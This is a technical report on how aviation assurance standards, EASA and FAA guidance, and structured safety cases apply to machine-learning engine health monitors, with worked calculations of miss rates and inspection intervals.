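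Later that month, SAE International published *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), which extends the engine process to the whole aircraft and to equipment on the ground. The FAA's December 2025 update to AC 43-218 was only editorial. EASA's *IMRBPB issue papers*, a list that runs to May 2026, has no new papers from 2025 or 2026 with titles about health monitoring. The most recent paper on that subject dates from 2023 and concerns how to determine whether a monitor is effective.

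Helicopters have had vibration monitors for much longer, but maintenance credit has been slow to come there too. According to EASA minutes, apparently from 2023, operators had not yet used any helicopter monitoring system certified for credit under the relevant issue paper.

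## How aviation assurance standards treat learned software

Before an airline can rely on a monitor, someone has to show that its software works. Aviation has settled methods for showing this when people write the software to a specification. Regulators and industry are still developing equivalent methods for software that learns from data, and most of what they have produced so far is guidance or drafts.

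### From hazard to assurance level

The established method rests on three documents. ARP4754B, from SAE International, covers the development of aircraft systems, and its companion ARP4761A covers safety assessment. DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, covers software. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, set out how these standards fit together. In outline:

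1. Engineers list the system's functions and work out the worst effect on the aircraft if each one fails.
2. The severity of that effect sets an assurance level from A to E.
3. Developers write requirements for the software, refine them into a detailed design and then write the code. They must be able to trace all of the code back to requirements.
4. They test the code against the requirements and measure how much of it the tests exercised.

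The table gives the usual values for large airliners.

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No requirement |
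| None | No limit | E | 0 | No requirement |

If a program raises an alarm when the latest residual and the previous one both exceed 3, a single test in which both exceed 3 runs every statement. Level B needs a second test in which the alarm stays off. Level A needs three tests (both high, only the latest high, only the previous one high) to show that each condition can change the result by itself.

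The permitted rate applies to the failure as a whole, including any hardware causes. DO-178C prescribes how much work developers must do to avoid and find mistakes in software, but it does not assign the software a failure rate.

The assurance level for an engine monitor depends on how it is used. If every inspection continues, a missed fault has minor consequences and the level is low. The level would be higher for a monitor that replaces the exhaust temperature check in the FAA's 2008 directive, because a single model would monitor both of an aircraft's engines and could miss the same wear in each. An airliner can land on one engine, but both engines on one A321 stalled during the same climb.

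### Where the method fails for a learned model

A requirement for a monitor can state a goal, such as detecting turbine wear within 100 flights of onset in 99% of cases. Developers then need requirements detailed enough to write code from, but nobody can write down what a degrading engine looks like across 14 sensors and every route. A learning algorithm instead finds the pattern in old records and stores it as weights.

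According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting a standard for learned systems, people cannot directly understand the design of a complex learned model or trace its details back to the functions the aircraft needs. EUROCAE is the European body that develops aviation standards alongside SAE and RTCA.

Code coverage also fails for neural networks, because it doesn't depend on the trained parameters. A network with 129 inputs, layers of 64 and 32 units and one output, about the size that Cohen and colleagues used on N-CMAPSS, has 10,433 parameters. The code that runs it is a few short loops that multiply and add, so one test flight can execute nearly every line. Replacing the parameters with random numbers would ruin the monitor but leave the coverage figure unchanged. Testing every pattern of hidden-unit activity is also impossible,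 since if each of the 96 hidden units can be on or off, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ patterns.

The older method, which traces requirements through to settings, still suits everything around the network. It is a good way to find mistakes like those on the helicopter G-REDL, whose gearbox monitor used wrong speed ratios and took data from a sensor that was now on a different gearbox.

A learned model also makes errors when it works as designed. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as performance at stated thresholds, with an accepted amount of error. The safety assessment therefore has to include a measured miss rate for the monitor. By the rule of thumb used for false alarms, a monitor must catch about 300 faults without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. The example fleet, with a new fault about every three days, would need about two and a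 half years to produce that many.

### Monitors that run on the ground

DO-178C applies to software on aircraft, and a companion document, DO-278A, applies to ground systems for air traffic management. A learned engine monitor usually runs on an airline's or manufacturer's server, which neither document covers. Under IP 197, the international amendment on health monitoring, aircraft certification staff likewise approve only the features on board.

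To fill this gap, EASA (2026) suggested to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Under this test, whether an engine monitor needs qualification depends on whether its use is advisory or credited. Scheduled inspections eventually check an advisory monitor's results, both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. Nobody checks a credited monitor when it raises no alarm, so it would need qualification.

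### EASA's levels of AI

The most detailed scheme for learned software is EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 of which was published in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It applies to machine learning in any safety-related part of aviation, and applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

An applicant first classifies the system by the role it leaves to people:

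| Level | Role of the AI | Possible engine example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses data, with no link to decisions | Archiving and sorting sensor data |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Recommending a removal to an engineer |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Rescheduling inspections, with an engineer able to intervene |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Rescheduling inspections with nobody watching |

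A system's level and the severity of its failure together determine which objectives apply. Most engine monitors would be Level 1, which carries the lightest demands. Those demands suit an alarm, because an engineer receives it and decides what to do. They suit a credited monitor less well, because it usually raises no alarm, and an engineer may never look at that output. The severity of a missed fault therefore matters more than the level in deciding how much evidence a credited monitor needs.

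### The operational design domain

The applicant next describes the conditions in which the system will work. The operational domain covers the whole system, for example one engine type on an airline's short-haul routes. The operational design domain covers only the learned part, in more detail. Werner and colleagues explain that it must give the ranges and distributions of the parameters within which the model should work. For an engine monitor, these would include altitude, speed, throttle, outside temperature, the number of snapshots per flight and the number of flights since the last compressor wash.

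Developers have to describe which combinations of operating conditions can occur, as well as the range of each condition, because an airliner may fly at sea level or at Mach 0.84 but not both at once. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues gave what they call the first rigorous account of operational design domains for aviation products that use machine learning.

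Developers use the domain to choose training data, to check that those data are complete, and to decide what the model should do with data from outside the domain. For an engine monitor, a sensible response to a flight outside the domain is to withhold the estimate and return to the scheduled inspection, as airlines may have to do when data are missing.

Some of the conditions that matter are hard to record, so an engine can stay within every listed range and still differ in one that affects how long it lasts. The two Air New Zealand engines whose turbine blades broke early had flown within the conditions that Rolls-Royce's model was meant to handle, but the cracks were further along than it predicted.

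### Testing C-MAPSS against the data requirements

EASA expects training, validation and test data to represent the conditions in which the system will operate, according to *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's article on the agency's proposed rules. The agency also expects developers to be able to trace the data, keep the data sets independent of one another, control their quality and label them where necessary.

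C-MAPSS does badly as the data for a monitor of airliner engines in service.

| Requirement | What C-MAPSS contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the flight conditions | At most six fixed conditions | Fails |
| Cover the faults | Wear in the high-pressure compressor and fan | Fails |
| Represent engines in service | Lives of a few hundred flights, no washes, repairs or failing sensors | Fails |
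| Correct labels | Exact remaining life, but no onset | Passes for remaining life, fails for detection |
| Traceable origin | A published formula, but no record of each engine's damage | Passes in part |
| Independent test data | Separate test engines | Passes as supplied |

The failure of the C-MAPSS data to cover flight conditions is the easiest to measure. Suppose developers divide altitude into nine bands, speed into five and outside temperature into five, giving 225 combinations. Even if airliners fly in only 60 of them, the six C-MAPSS conditions cover just a tenth of those. The data also contain no hot or cold days. In the FD001 subset, the air entering the fan is at 15 °C in every row, although outside temperature is one of the largest influences on exhaust temperature.

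The test engines meet the independence requirement because none of them appears in the training files. But the same simulator and damage formula produced both sets, so the test cannot reveal an error in the formula. Researchers also weaken the independence when they choose a model's settings by its test error, as they did in several of the remaining-life studies.

Whether a dataset meets these requirements depends on the declared domain. If developers declared the domain to be a simulated engine in six operating conditions with compressor or fan wear, C-MAPSS would satisfy nearly every requirement for estimating remaining life, but no airline operates such an engine. N-CMAPSS would do better on flight conditions, faults and onset labels, but it has flights from only one aircraft and no maintenance. Neither dataset could support approval of a monitor, though both remain useful for comparing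 methods before anyone collects fleet data.

### Learning assurance

Learning assurance replaces the step from requirements to code. Werner and colleagues summarise EASA's definition as everything needed to establish, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Traditional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's version follows a W because developers go down and up twice.

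In the first half of the process, developers collect and prepare data, choose a type of model, train it and verify the result on data kept out of training. In the second half, they turn the trained model into the software that will run in service and verify it again, because the conversion can change its output. For example, storing weights with fewer digits to save memory can move an output from just below an alarm threshold to just above it. Finally, they check the data and the learning process independently and confirm that the system meets its requirements.

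Most published C-MAPSS studies stop partway through the first half. They report the error on test engines but don't set an error limit in advance or test the version an airline would run.

EASA's objectives state what to achieve and usually leave the method open. The agency's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, studied three of the hardest parts: how well a model generalises to new data, whether a dataset is complete and representative, and whether small disturbances change the output.

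### Explanations for two audiences

Issue 02 separates two kinds of explainability. The first helps developers and investigators reconstruct why the system behaved as it did. After a missed turbine fault, they would need the readings, model version and threshold used on each flight. Good record-keeping provides much of this, even for a network that nobody can interpret.

The second kind of explanation is for the people who use the system. In its conference paper, EASA says the explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and warns that users may trust outputs too much or too little. The attribution maps that Nguyen and colleagues tested are poorly suited to this purpose because they can change when developers retrain the network. A lower bound on remaining life, with a warning when a flight falls outside the domain, would probably help users more.

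### Monitoring the monitor

EASA's proposal does not allow a model in a certified environment to keep learning in operation. To update a model, developers have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change. Organisations must also set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records.

An engine monitor's predictions are hard to check promptly. A shop visit may confirm turbine wear months after the alarm, and no one learns how long an engine removed early would have lasted. Airlines can track some indicators immediately, such as the share of flights outside the domain and the number of alerts. If the example fleet normally has two false alerts a day, it should have about 14 a week, and chance alone would produce 25 or more in only about one week in 200. Such a week would justify an investigation, but the count would not show whether the engines,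 the sensors or the weather had changed.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is turning the concept paper into rules in two stages. It published the notice for the first stage, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The specifications initially limit how severe the consequences of a system's failure may be.

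The second proposal will apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In November 2025, Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the proposal would come in 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it had not appeared by 10 September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

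The second proposal matters more for engine monitors. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulation on continuing airworthiness among those EASA intends to amend, and maintenance organisations among those affected. That regulation makes an aircraft's operator responsible for its maintenance programme, so it is the natural place for requirements on ground-based monitors.

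In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or logic. Little of this affects a typical engine monitor, but it could matter for Yan and colleagues' estimator, which learns to predict remaining life with a method from reinforcement learning.

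EASA gives two maintenance examples in Issue 02, neither of which covers engine monitoring. One schedules corrosion inspections according to how an aircraft has been used, and the other finds damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. They take up about four and five pages, compared with 26 for an example on predicting aircraft climb and descent rates. The corrosion example is closer to engine monitoring because it infers damage from exposure, as Rolls-Royce did for its turbine blades. The imaging example concerns the kind of inspection that can find cracks gas-path sensors cannot detect.

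### Is an engine monitor high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. For regulated products, these are chiefly AI systems that serve as safety components and need an independent assessment under the law governing the product. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

An advisory monitor on a ground server is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because every required inspection continues if it fails. The case for classifying a credited monitor as high-risk is stronger, since its failure could leave damage undetected, but it is unclear whether software on a server counts as an aircraft component. The Act's list of product laws adds to the doubt, because its aviation entry, as adopted in 2024, appears to cover only unmanned aircraft, whereas Article 108 changes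 the airworthiness rules for aircraft generally. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission took comments until 23 June on draft guidance with examples of how to classify systems.

The answer has less effect in aviation than elsewhere because the Act mostly does not impose its high-risk duties directly on aviation products. Article 108 instead requires aviation rulemakers to take those duties into account, which is why EASA wrote its 2025 proposal as a response to that part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For an engine monitor, the date of EASA's second proposal is more important than either of these.

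### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards, such as DO-178C, for the detailed method. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a standard for learned systems, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard centers on the machine learning constituent, a bounded package of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers assess the package as a unit, and existing standards still apply to the rest of the system.

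The August 2025 draft of the standard's first issue covered only models trained offline by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, and only up to level C. Those limits exclude much of the research on engine monitoring. A network trained on run-to-failure records to estimate remaining life would qualify. An autoencoder trained on healthy flights has no labelled answers, although a developer might argue that its input serves as the answer. The draft also covered only airborne and air traffic systems, so a monitor on an airline's server would be outside it, whatever its method.

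The cap at level C does not necessarily rule out more serious uses on board. ARP4754B allows two independent parts, each developed to level C, to protect together against a hazardous failure that would otherwise require level B. A learned monitor could be paired with a fixed exhaust temperature limit, but the two would not be independent if they used the same probe.

The standard, ED-324, is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, and in August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 working group page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish example applications and supporting information by June 2027.

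### The FAA's roadmap

The United States has no equivalent of EASA's proposed rules. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and describes systems that gain their abilities by learning as a new challenge for safety assurance. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA page on its machine learning research, states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

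The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety. An engine monitor with frozen weights is learned AI, while one that updated its baseline for a healthy engine after every flight would be learning AI and could gradually begin to classify a slow fault as normal.

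Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early. Under that approach, the evidence needed for certification would be decided project by project.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a paper in the US transport department's repository, applies an argument-based method to a learned system at level A, two levels above the committee's cap in the draft industry standard. The method, known as Overarching Properties, replaces a long list of objectives with three requirements. The stated behaviour must be what the users need, the system must behave that way in all foreseeable conditions, and anything else it does must be harmless.

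For an engine monitor, the first two amount to choosing a tolerable miss rate and measuring it across the operational design domain. The third is harder because developers would have to show that whatever else the network has learned, such as relying on flight count instead of sensor readings, cannot lead an airline to keep a worn engine in service.

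## Building the safety case for an engine health monitor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Standards such as DO-178C mostly tell developers what work to do, whereas in a safety case developers state the conclusion they want a regulator to accept and show why their evidence supports it. Safety cases suit learned engine monitors because regulators haven't yet settled what work would make such a monitor safe.

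### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the monitor raises an alarm in time for 99% of turbine faults". Evidence includes test results and inspection records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Hawkins bases this structure on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in the 1950s, which also includes the reason the evidence bears on the claim and the circumstances in which the claim would fail. For example, catching every fault on a test rig supports a claim about airliners only if faults grow on the rig as they do in flight.

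Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

| Element | What it holds | Example for an engine monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The monitor raises an alarm in time for 99% of turbine faults |
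| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue over each hazard separately |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Rig test results |
| Context | The setting in which a claim applies | One engine type on short-haul routes |
| Assumption | A statement left unproved on purpose | Faults start at most once in 100,000 engine hours |
| Justification | Why a choice is acceptable | The failure limit comes from the engine rules |

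In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), arrows link each goal to the claims or evidence that support it. The notation forbids loops, so no claim can support itself. It has long been used in aviation, including in the *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) for the British military jet. The working group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument, because mixing them produces long documents in which readers lose sight of the risks. Risk arguments cover how the design controls each hazard, confidence arguments cover why the evidence is trustworthy, and operational arguments cover what users must keep doing. For an engine monitor, "the alarm comes in time" belongs in the risk argument, "the developers never saw the test engines" in the confidence argument, and "mechanics act on every alarm" in the operational argument.

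### Published patterns for learned systems

A safety case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in for a particular system. The best-known set for machine learning is in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS has six stages (scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment), each with its own GSN pattern. It is meant mainly for models trained offline on labelled examples.

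Several of its requirements apply directly to an engine monitor. Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what the machine-learning component must achieve. They may set less demanding requirements for it if a barrier that doesn't use machine learning also protects against the hazard. They must not see the data used for verification, because they could train the model to pass those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. If they use simulated data, they have to identify how the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences don't matter.

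*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned system that brakes a car for pedestrians, a process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds patterns for a learned sensor, a safety monitor and a system that changes over time. It also provides templates for "defeaters", reasons an argument might be wrong, and its developers held workshops with defence staff and outside experts to look for them. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) presents patterns for cars and lists newer methods such as BIG-Argument and PRAISE.

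For aircraft health monitoring, the closest published equivalent appears to be *Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies* (Bieber, Lee and Mitici, 2020), a hazard study from the European research project ReMAP. It covers the hazards, their severity and the barriers against them, but isn't written in GSN.

### An example monitor and its hazards

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a fault in one engine type's high-pressure turbine slowly burns away the fixed vanes. It starts once in 100,000 engine flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) and shifts the gas-path readings as it grows. If nobody finds it, it causes a hazardous failure 400 flights after onset. As in the earlier borescope example, the damage becomes visible 100 flights after onset, the airline needs 50 flights to arrange a removal, and inspections every 125 flights together miss 1% of faults if their errors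 are independent.

With those inspections, the rate of hazardous failures is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per engine flight hour, the upper end of the range in the engine rules.

The airline buys a learned monitor for this fault. In the advisory version, the airline continues every inspection, while in the credited version the monitor replaces the inspection. Maintenance planners cannot currently agree to the credited version, because IP 180 lets a monitor replace only non-safety tasks, but the example shows how much evidence replacing a safety inspection would need.

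In 2019, Lee, Mitici and colleagues held a session with ten maintenance experts to brainstorm what could go wrong with such systems. The session yielded a list of 41 hazards, 20 of which arise only with predictive maintenance (*Analyzing Emerging Challenges for Data-Driven Predictive Aircraft Maintenance*, 2023). The table groups the main hazards and compares how the two versions would protect against them.

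| Hazard | Possible cause | Advisory version | Credited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed onset | Threshold too high, or a fault unlike the training data | Inspection still finds 99% | Only the monitor's own miss rate protects the engine |
| Late alarm | Weak early signal, slow data transfer | Inspection may find the fault first | Alarm must come within 350 flights of onset |
| Overlong life estimate | Fault grows faster than expected | Nobody may use the estimate to delay an inspection | Airline acts within 50 flights of an alarm, whatever the estimate |
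| False alarm | Sensor fault, unusual weather | Check the data before opening the engine | Same |
| Silent loss of data | Failed sensor or data link | Inspections continue | Missing reports bring the inspection back |
| Staff stop looking | Trust in the monitor, or too many false alarms | Inspections may become careless | Nobody looks unless an alarm sounds |

Bieber and colleagues add the case in which the alarm is right but the repair is wrong. They consider this case as severe as the failure the monitor was meant to prevent, because a wrong repair could cause that failure.

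### The two arguments

| GSN element | Advisory version | Credited version |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The engine is at least as safe with the monitor as without it | The turbine fault causes at most one hazardous failure in 10 million engine hours |
| Context | Inspections continue every 125 flights | Inspections stop while the monitor is working |
| Strategy | Show that the existing protection is intact and that extra work does little harm | Follow a fault from onset to repair and show that every step works |
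| Supporting goals | Inspections stay as frequent and as careful; false alarms cause little harm; nobody postpones work because of the monitor | Alarms come in time; staff notice lost data; staff act on alarms; unfamiliar flights bring the inspection back; any decline in performance comes to light |
| Solutions | Inspection records, false-alarm counts | Real and rig faults, data-link tests, records of each response |
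| Main assumption | Mechanics do not relax because they have a monitor | Faults start no more often than once in 100,000 hours |

The advisory argument does not depend on the monitor's miss rate. It would hold even for a monitor that never raised an alarm, provided the mechanics kept inspecting as before. Bieber and colleagues reach a similar result by grading severity. If a hidden failure counts as "major", they also grade the loss of the monitor that guards against it as major, but if the monitor only informs planners, they grade its loss as a slight reduction in safety margin. Their scale stops at major because, they say, a single component failure in a modern aircraft is almost never worse, so the scale does not cover the turbine fault in this example.

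Both versions have to account for harm from false alarms, because mechanics can damage an engine or leave something loose when they open it. Suppose one borescope inspection in 100,000 leads to a hazardous failure, and each flight lasts two hours. Inspections every 125 flights then add 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 flights would add only 5 × 10⁻⁹. But if it flagged 3.4% of healthy flights, as the autoencoder of Sánchez and colleagues did on FD001, and every flag led to an inspection, it would add 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the whole limit even if the monitor misses no faults.

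### How many faults the monitor must catch

In the credited version, no other barrier catches the fault. Faults start at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the limit is 10⁻⁷, so the monitor may miss at most

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁵ = 1%

of them. An alarm that comes too late to act on counts as a miss.

To show this by testing, developers need the monitor to catch n faults in a row. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Catching 299 faults without a miss therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, in line with the earlier rule of thumb of about 300. One miss raises the requirement to 473 faults, and two misses raise it to 628.

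Even a good monitor will often fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of faults, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299, and one that misses 0.1% still fails about a quarter of the time. Real faults of this kind are also scarce. The example fleet flies about 4,000 engine hours a day, so it would have one every 25 days and need more than 20 years to collect 299.

The detector can't be allowed the whole 1%, because a fault also escapes if the data stop arriving or staff ignore the alarm. If the developers allow 0.1% for undetected data loss and 0.3% for ignored alarms, 0.6% is left for the detector, and it must catch about 500 faults without a miss to show that it meets that limit. The developers would also need evidence that staff ignore no more than about one genuine alarm in 330.

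### Why 709 simulated engines are not 709 failures

The 709 training engines in C-MAPSS that run to failure don't count toward the number the calculation requires, though there are more than twice as many as needed. The calculation assumes that each fault is an independent example of what will happen in the fleet, but one simulator and one damage formula produced all 709. If real turbine damage grows differently from the formula, every simulated engine is wrong in the same way. The engines also can't provide an independent test of a monitor trained on them, and none of them has a turbine fault.

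Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the simulator differs from reality in a way that would make the monitor miss real faults. A perfect result on 709 simulated engines, or even 700,000, would not change that probability. Only evidence about the simulator, such as a comparison with real engines, can reduce it. AMLAS therefore calls for developers to show that the gaps in a simulation are harmless.

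The 95% confidence in the calculation accounts only for chance in which faults the test included. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument, including its assumptions, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice.

### What other barriers add

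A second barrier greatly reduces the evidence the monitor needs. If mechanics keep a borescope inspection every 250 flights, and that inspection misses 10% of faults, the monitor may also miss 10%, because the two together would miss only 1%. Showing that the monitor's miss rate is below 10% takes only 29 faults without a miss.

A barrier helps only if it can detect the fault in time. Oil debris detectors catch metal from bearings and gears, but burning turbine vanes shed no metal into the oil. Vibration limits respond to an unbalanced rotor. Because the vanes don't rotate, vibration would rise only if debris damaged the blades behind them. Neither method adds much to borescope inspection for burning vanes, though both would be far more useful than a gas-path monitor for a failing bearing.

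The 10% of 10% calculation is also valid only if the two barriers fail independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Suppose one fault in ten grows unusually fast, and the monitor and the inspection each miss 55% of the fast faults and 5% of the slow ones. Each barrier still misses 10% overall, but the two together miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of faults, more than three times the permitted 1%, even though neither barrier affects the other. To measure the joint miss rate without assuming independence, the airline would need the original 299 faults.

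Barriers can also share equipment. If one recorder stores the vibration, oil and gas-path data, a faulty data card can disable monitoring of all three. A faulty card stopped the alerts on the helicopter G-REDL.

People are another link between barriers. Lee and colleagues describe an Airbus A321 that landed hard in Fuerteventura in 2016. The load peaked at 3.32 g for less than a second, and the onboard system sent the pilots a report only for loads lasting at least two seconds. A different report reached the airline's maintenance centre, but staff could not interpret it properly in time. Mechanics inspected the aircraft, found no damage and released it, and it made another flight with serious damage.

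After a hard landing at Manchester in 2008, engineers decided that no inspection was necessary because the recorded values had not passed the threshold, and the maintenance manual supported that decision. Because there was no alert, they skipped the inspection that could have found the damage the monitor had missed. That damage came from a hard landing, not engine wear, but any mechanic with an engine monitor could reason the same way.

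### When staff ignore an alarm

Staff can also fail to act on a correct alarm. In April 2017, a Boeing 787 lost cabin pressure in flight when one of its two air conditioning systems failed while the other was switched off, as the rules allowed. The aircraft's health monitor had sent an alert about the failed system ten days earlier, after a repair. Staff scheduled a check but took no further action when the alert recurred on each of the next 15 flights, and the system failed six days before the check was due. The airline said that the monitor has just over 1,200 different alerts, that some go off needlessly, and that staff had come to doubt this one.

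Maintenance staff can also miss a warning because of how it is displayed. In December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter lost control of its direction while landing on a North Sea platform because a tail rotor bearing had failed. Its vibration monitor had detected the problem the day before, but maintenance staff missed the warning because it was visible only if they zoomed in on the chart.

With one false alarm per 1,000 flights, the example fleet would have two a day, or about 50 for every genuine turbine fault. The credited argument depends on staff treating the 51st alarm as seriously as the first. An airline could test this by occasionally adding simulated faults to the data feed and recording how many of the simulated faults staff follow up. The test would need a safeguard so that nobody opens a healthy engine.

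### Introducing the monitor in stages

Bieber and colleagues suggest keeping human inspections but doing them less often, and introducing a monitor alongside the standard procedures so that airlines can compare the two. In the example, the inspection interval could grow in steps as evidence accumulates. The table assumes that the barriers fail independently.

| Flights between inspections | Faults the inspections miss | Faults the monitor may miss | Faults to catch without a miss |
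|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1% | All | None |
| 250 | 10% | 10% | 29 |
| 500 | 55% | 1.8% | 164 |
| 1,000 | 77.5% | 1.3% | 231 |
| No inspections | 100% | 1% | 299 |

Doubling the inspection interval from 125 flights to 250 requires evidence from 29 faults, which the example fleet would have in about two years. Doubling it again to 500 requires 164 faults, or about 11 years. The first step halves the number of inspections, so an airline could gain most of the practical benefit early. Since the barriers probably don't fail independently, it would be prudent to require well over 29 faults even for that step.

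During the comparison period, mechanics who inspect every 125 flights usually find the damage 100 to 225 flights after onset, but the monitor has until 350 flights after onset to raise its alarm. If the monitor hasn't raised an alarm by the time they find the damage, the airline can't tell whether it would have done so in time. The airline could count every such case as a miss, which is safe but would make a good monitor look worse than it is.

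Mechanics who do the scheduled inspections should not know what the monitor has reported. If they knew, they would look harder after an alarm and less carefully without one, and the comparison would no longer measure two separate barriers. A different crew could inspect engines after alarms.

### Test rigs and checks on the inputs

Rig tests can supply some of the missing faults. Engineers introduce a defect, let it grow and check whether the monitor responds. Bieber and colleagues class this as direct evidence, alongside experience from aircraft in service, and add that developers must show that ground results hold in flight. If the monitor catches all 30 faults in a rig test, the miss rate on such faults is below 9.5% with 95% confidence. That could support a monitor used with an inspection every 250 flights, but not one used alone.

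Each flight outside the monitor's operational design domain could count towards triggering a manual inspection. AMLAS gives the similar example of a car that hands control back to its driver when the light drops below the level assumed in development. The engine monitor should also send a report after every flight, even when it finds no fault, so that staff can tell a healthy engine from a broken data link. If ten reports in a row are missing, manual inspections resume.

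Mathematical proof can supplement testing for some properties of a network. Collins Aerospace supplied a convolutional network that estimates remaining life as a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), and said one possible benefit of such estimates was to lengthen inspection intervals or eliminate them. A proof might show, for example, that small sensor noise can never change an estimate by more than five flights. According to AMLAS, such results help only when developers express them in terms that matter in service. A proof that noise barely affects the estimate would not show that the network detects burning vanes.

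### A rule for withdrawing credit

In the credited version, the first sign that the monitor has missed a fault may be the failure itself. If the monitor missed 3% of faults, three times the permitted rate, the example fleet would have a hazardous failure about every two years, but would still have about a 65% chance of none in the first year. A first year without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the monitor meets the permitted rate. Mechanics can find missed faults sooner if they examine the turbine whenever an engine is in the shop for another reason, and if the airline keeps inspecting a random sample of engines.

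The airline and regulator should agree in writing beforehand on what would end the credit. One confirmed miss would be enough in this example, since it raises the required number of faults from 299 to 473. Other triggers could be a sharp rise in false alarms, too many flights outside the domain, or a change to a sensor. A retrained model would need fresh evidence, because results from the old version don't automatically apply to the new one. If the airline waits until after a miss to set the rule, the cost of bringing the inspections back will influence its decision.

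### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Developers who set out to show that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, has made this criticism since at least 2011. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

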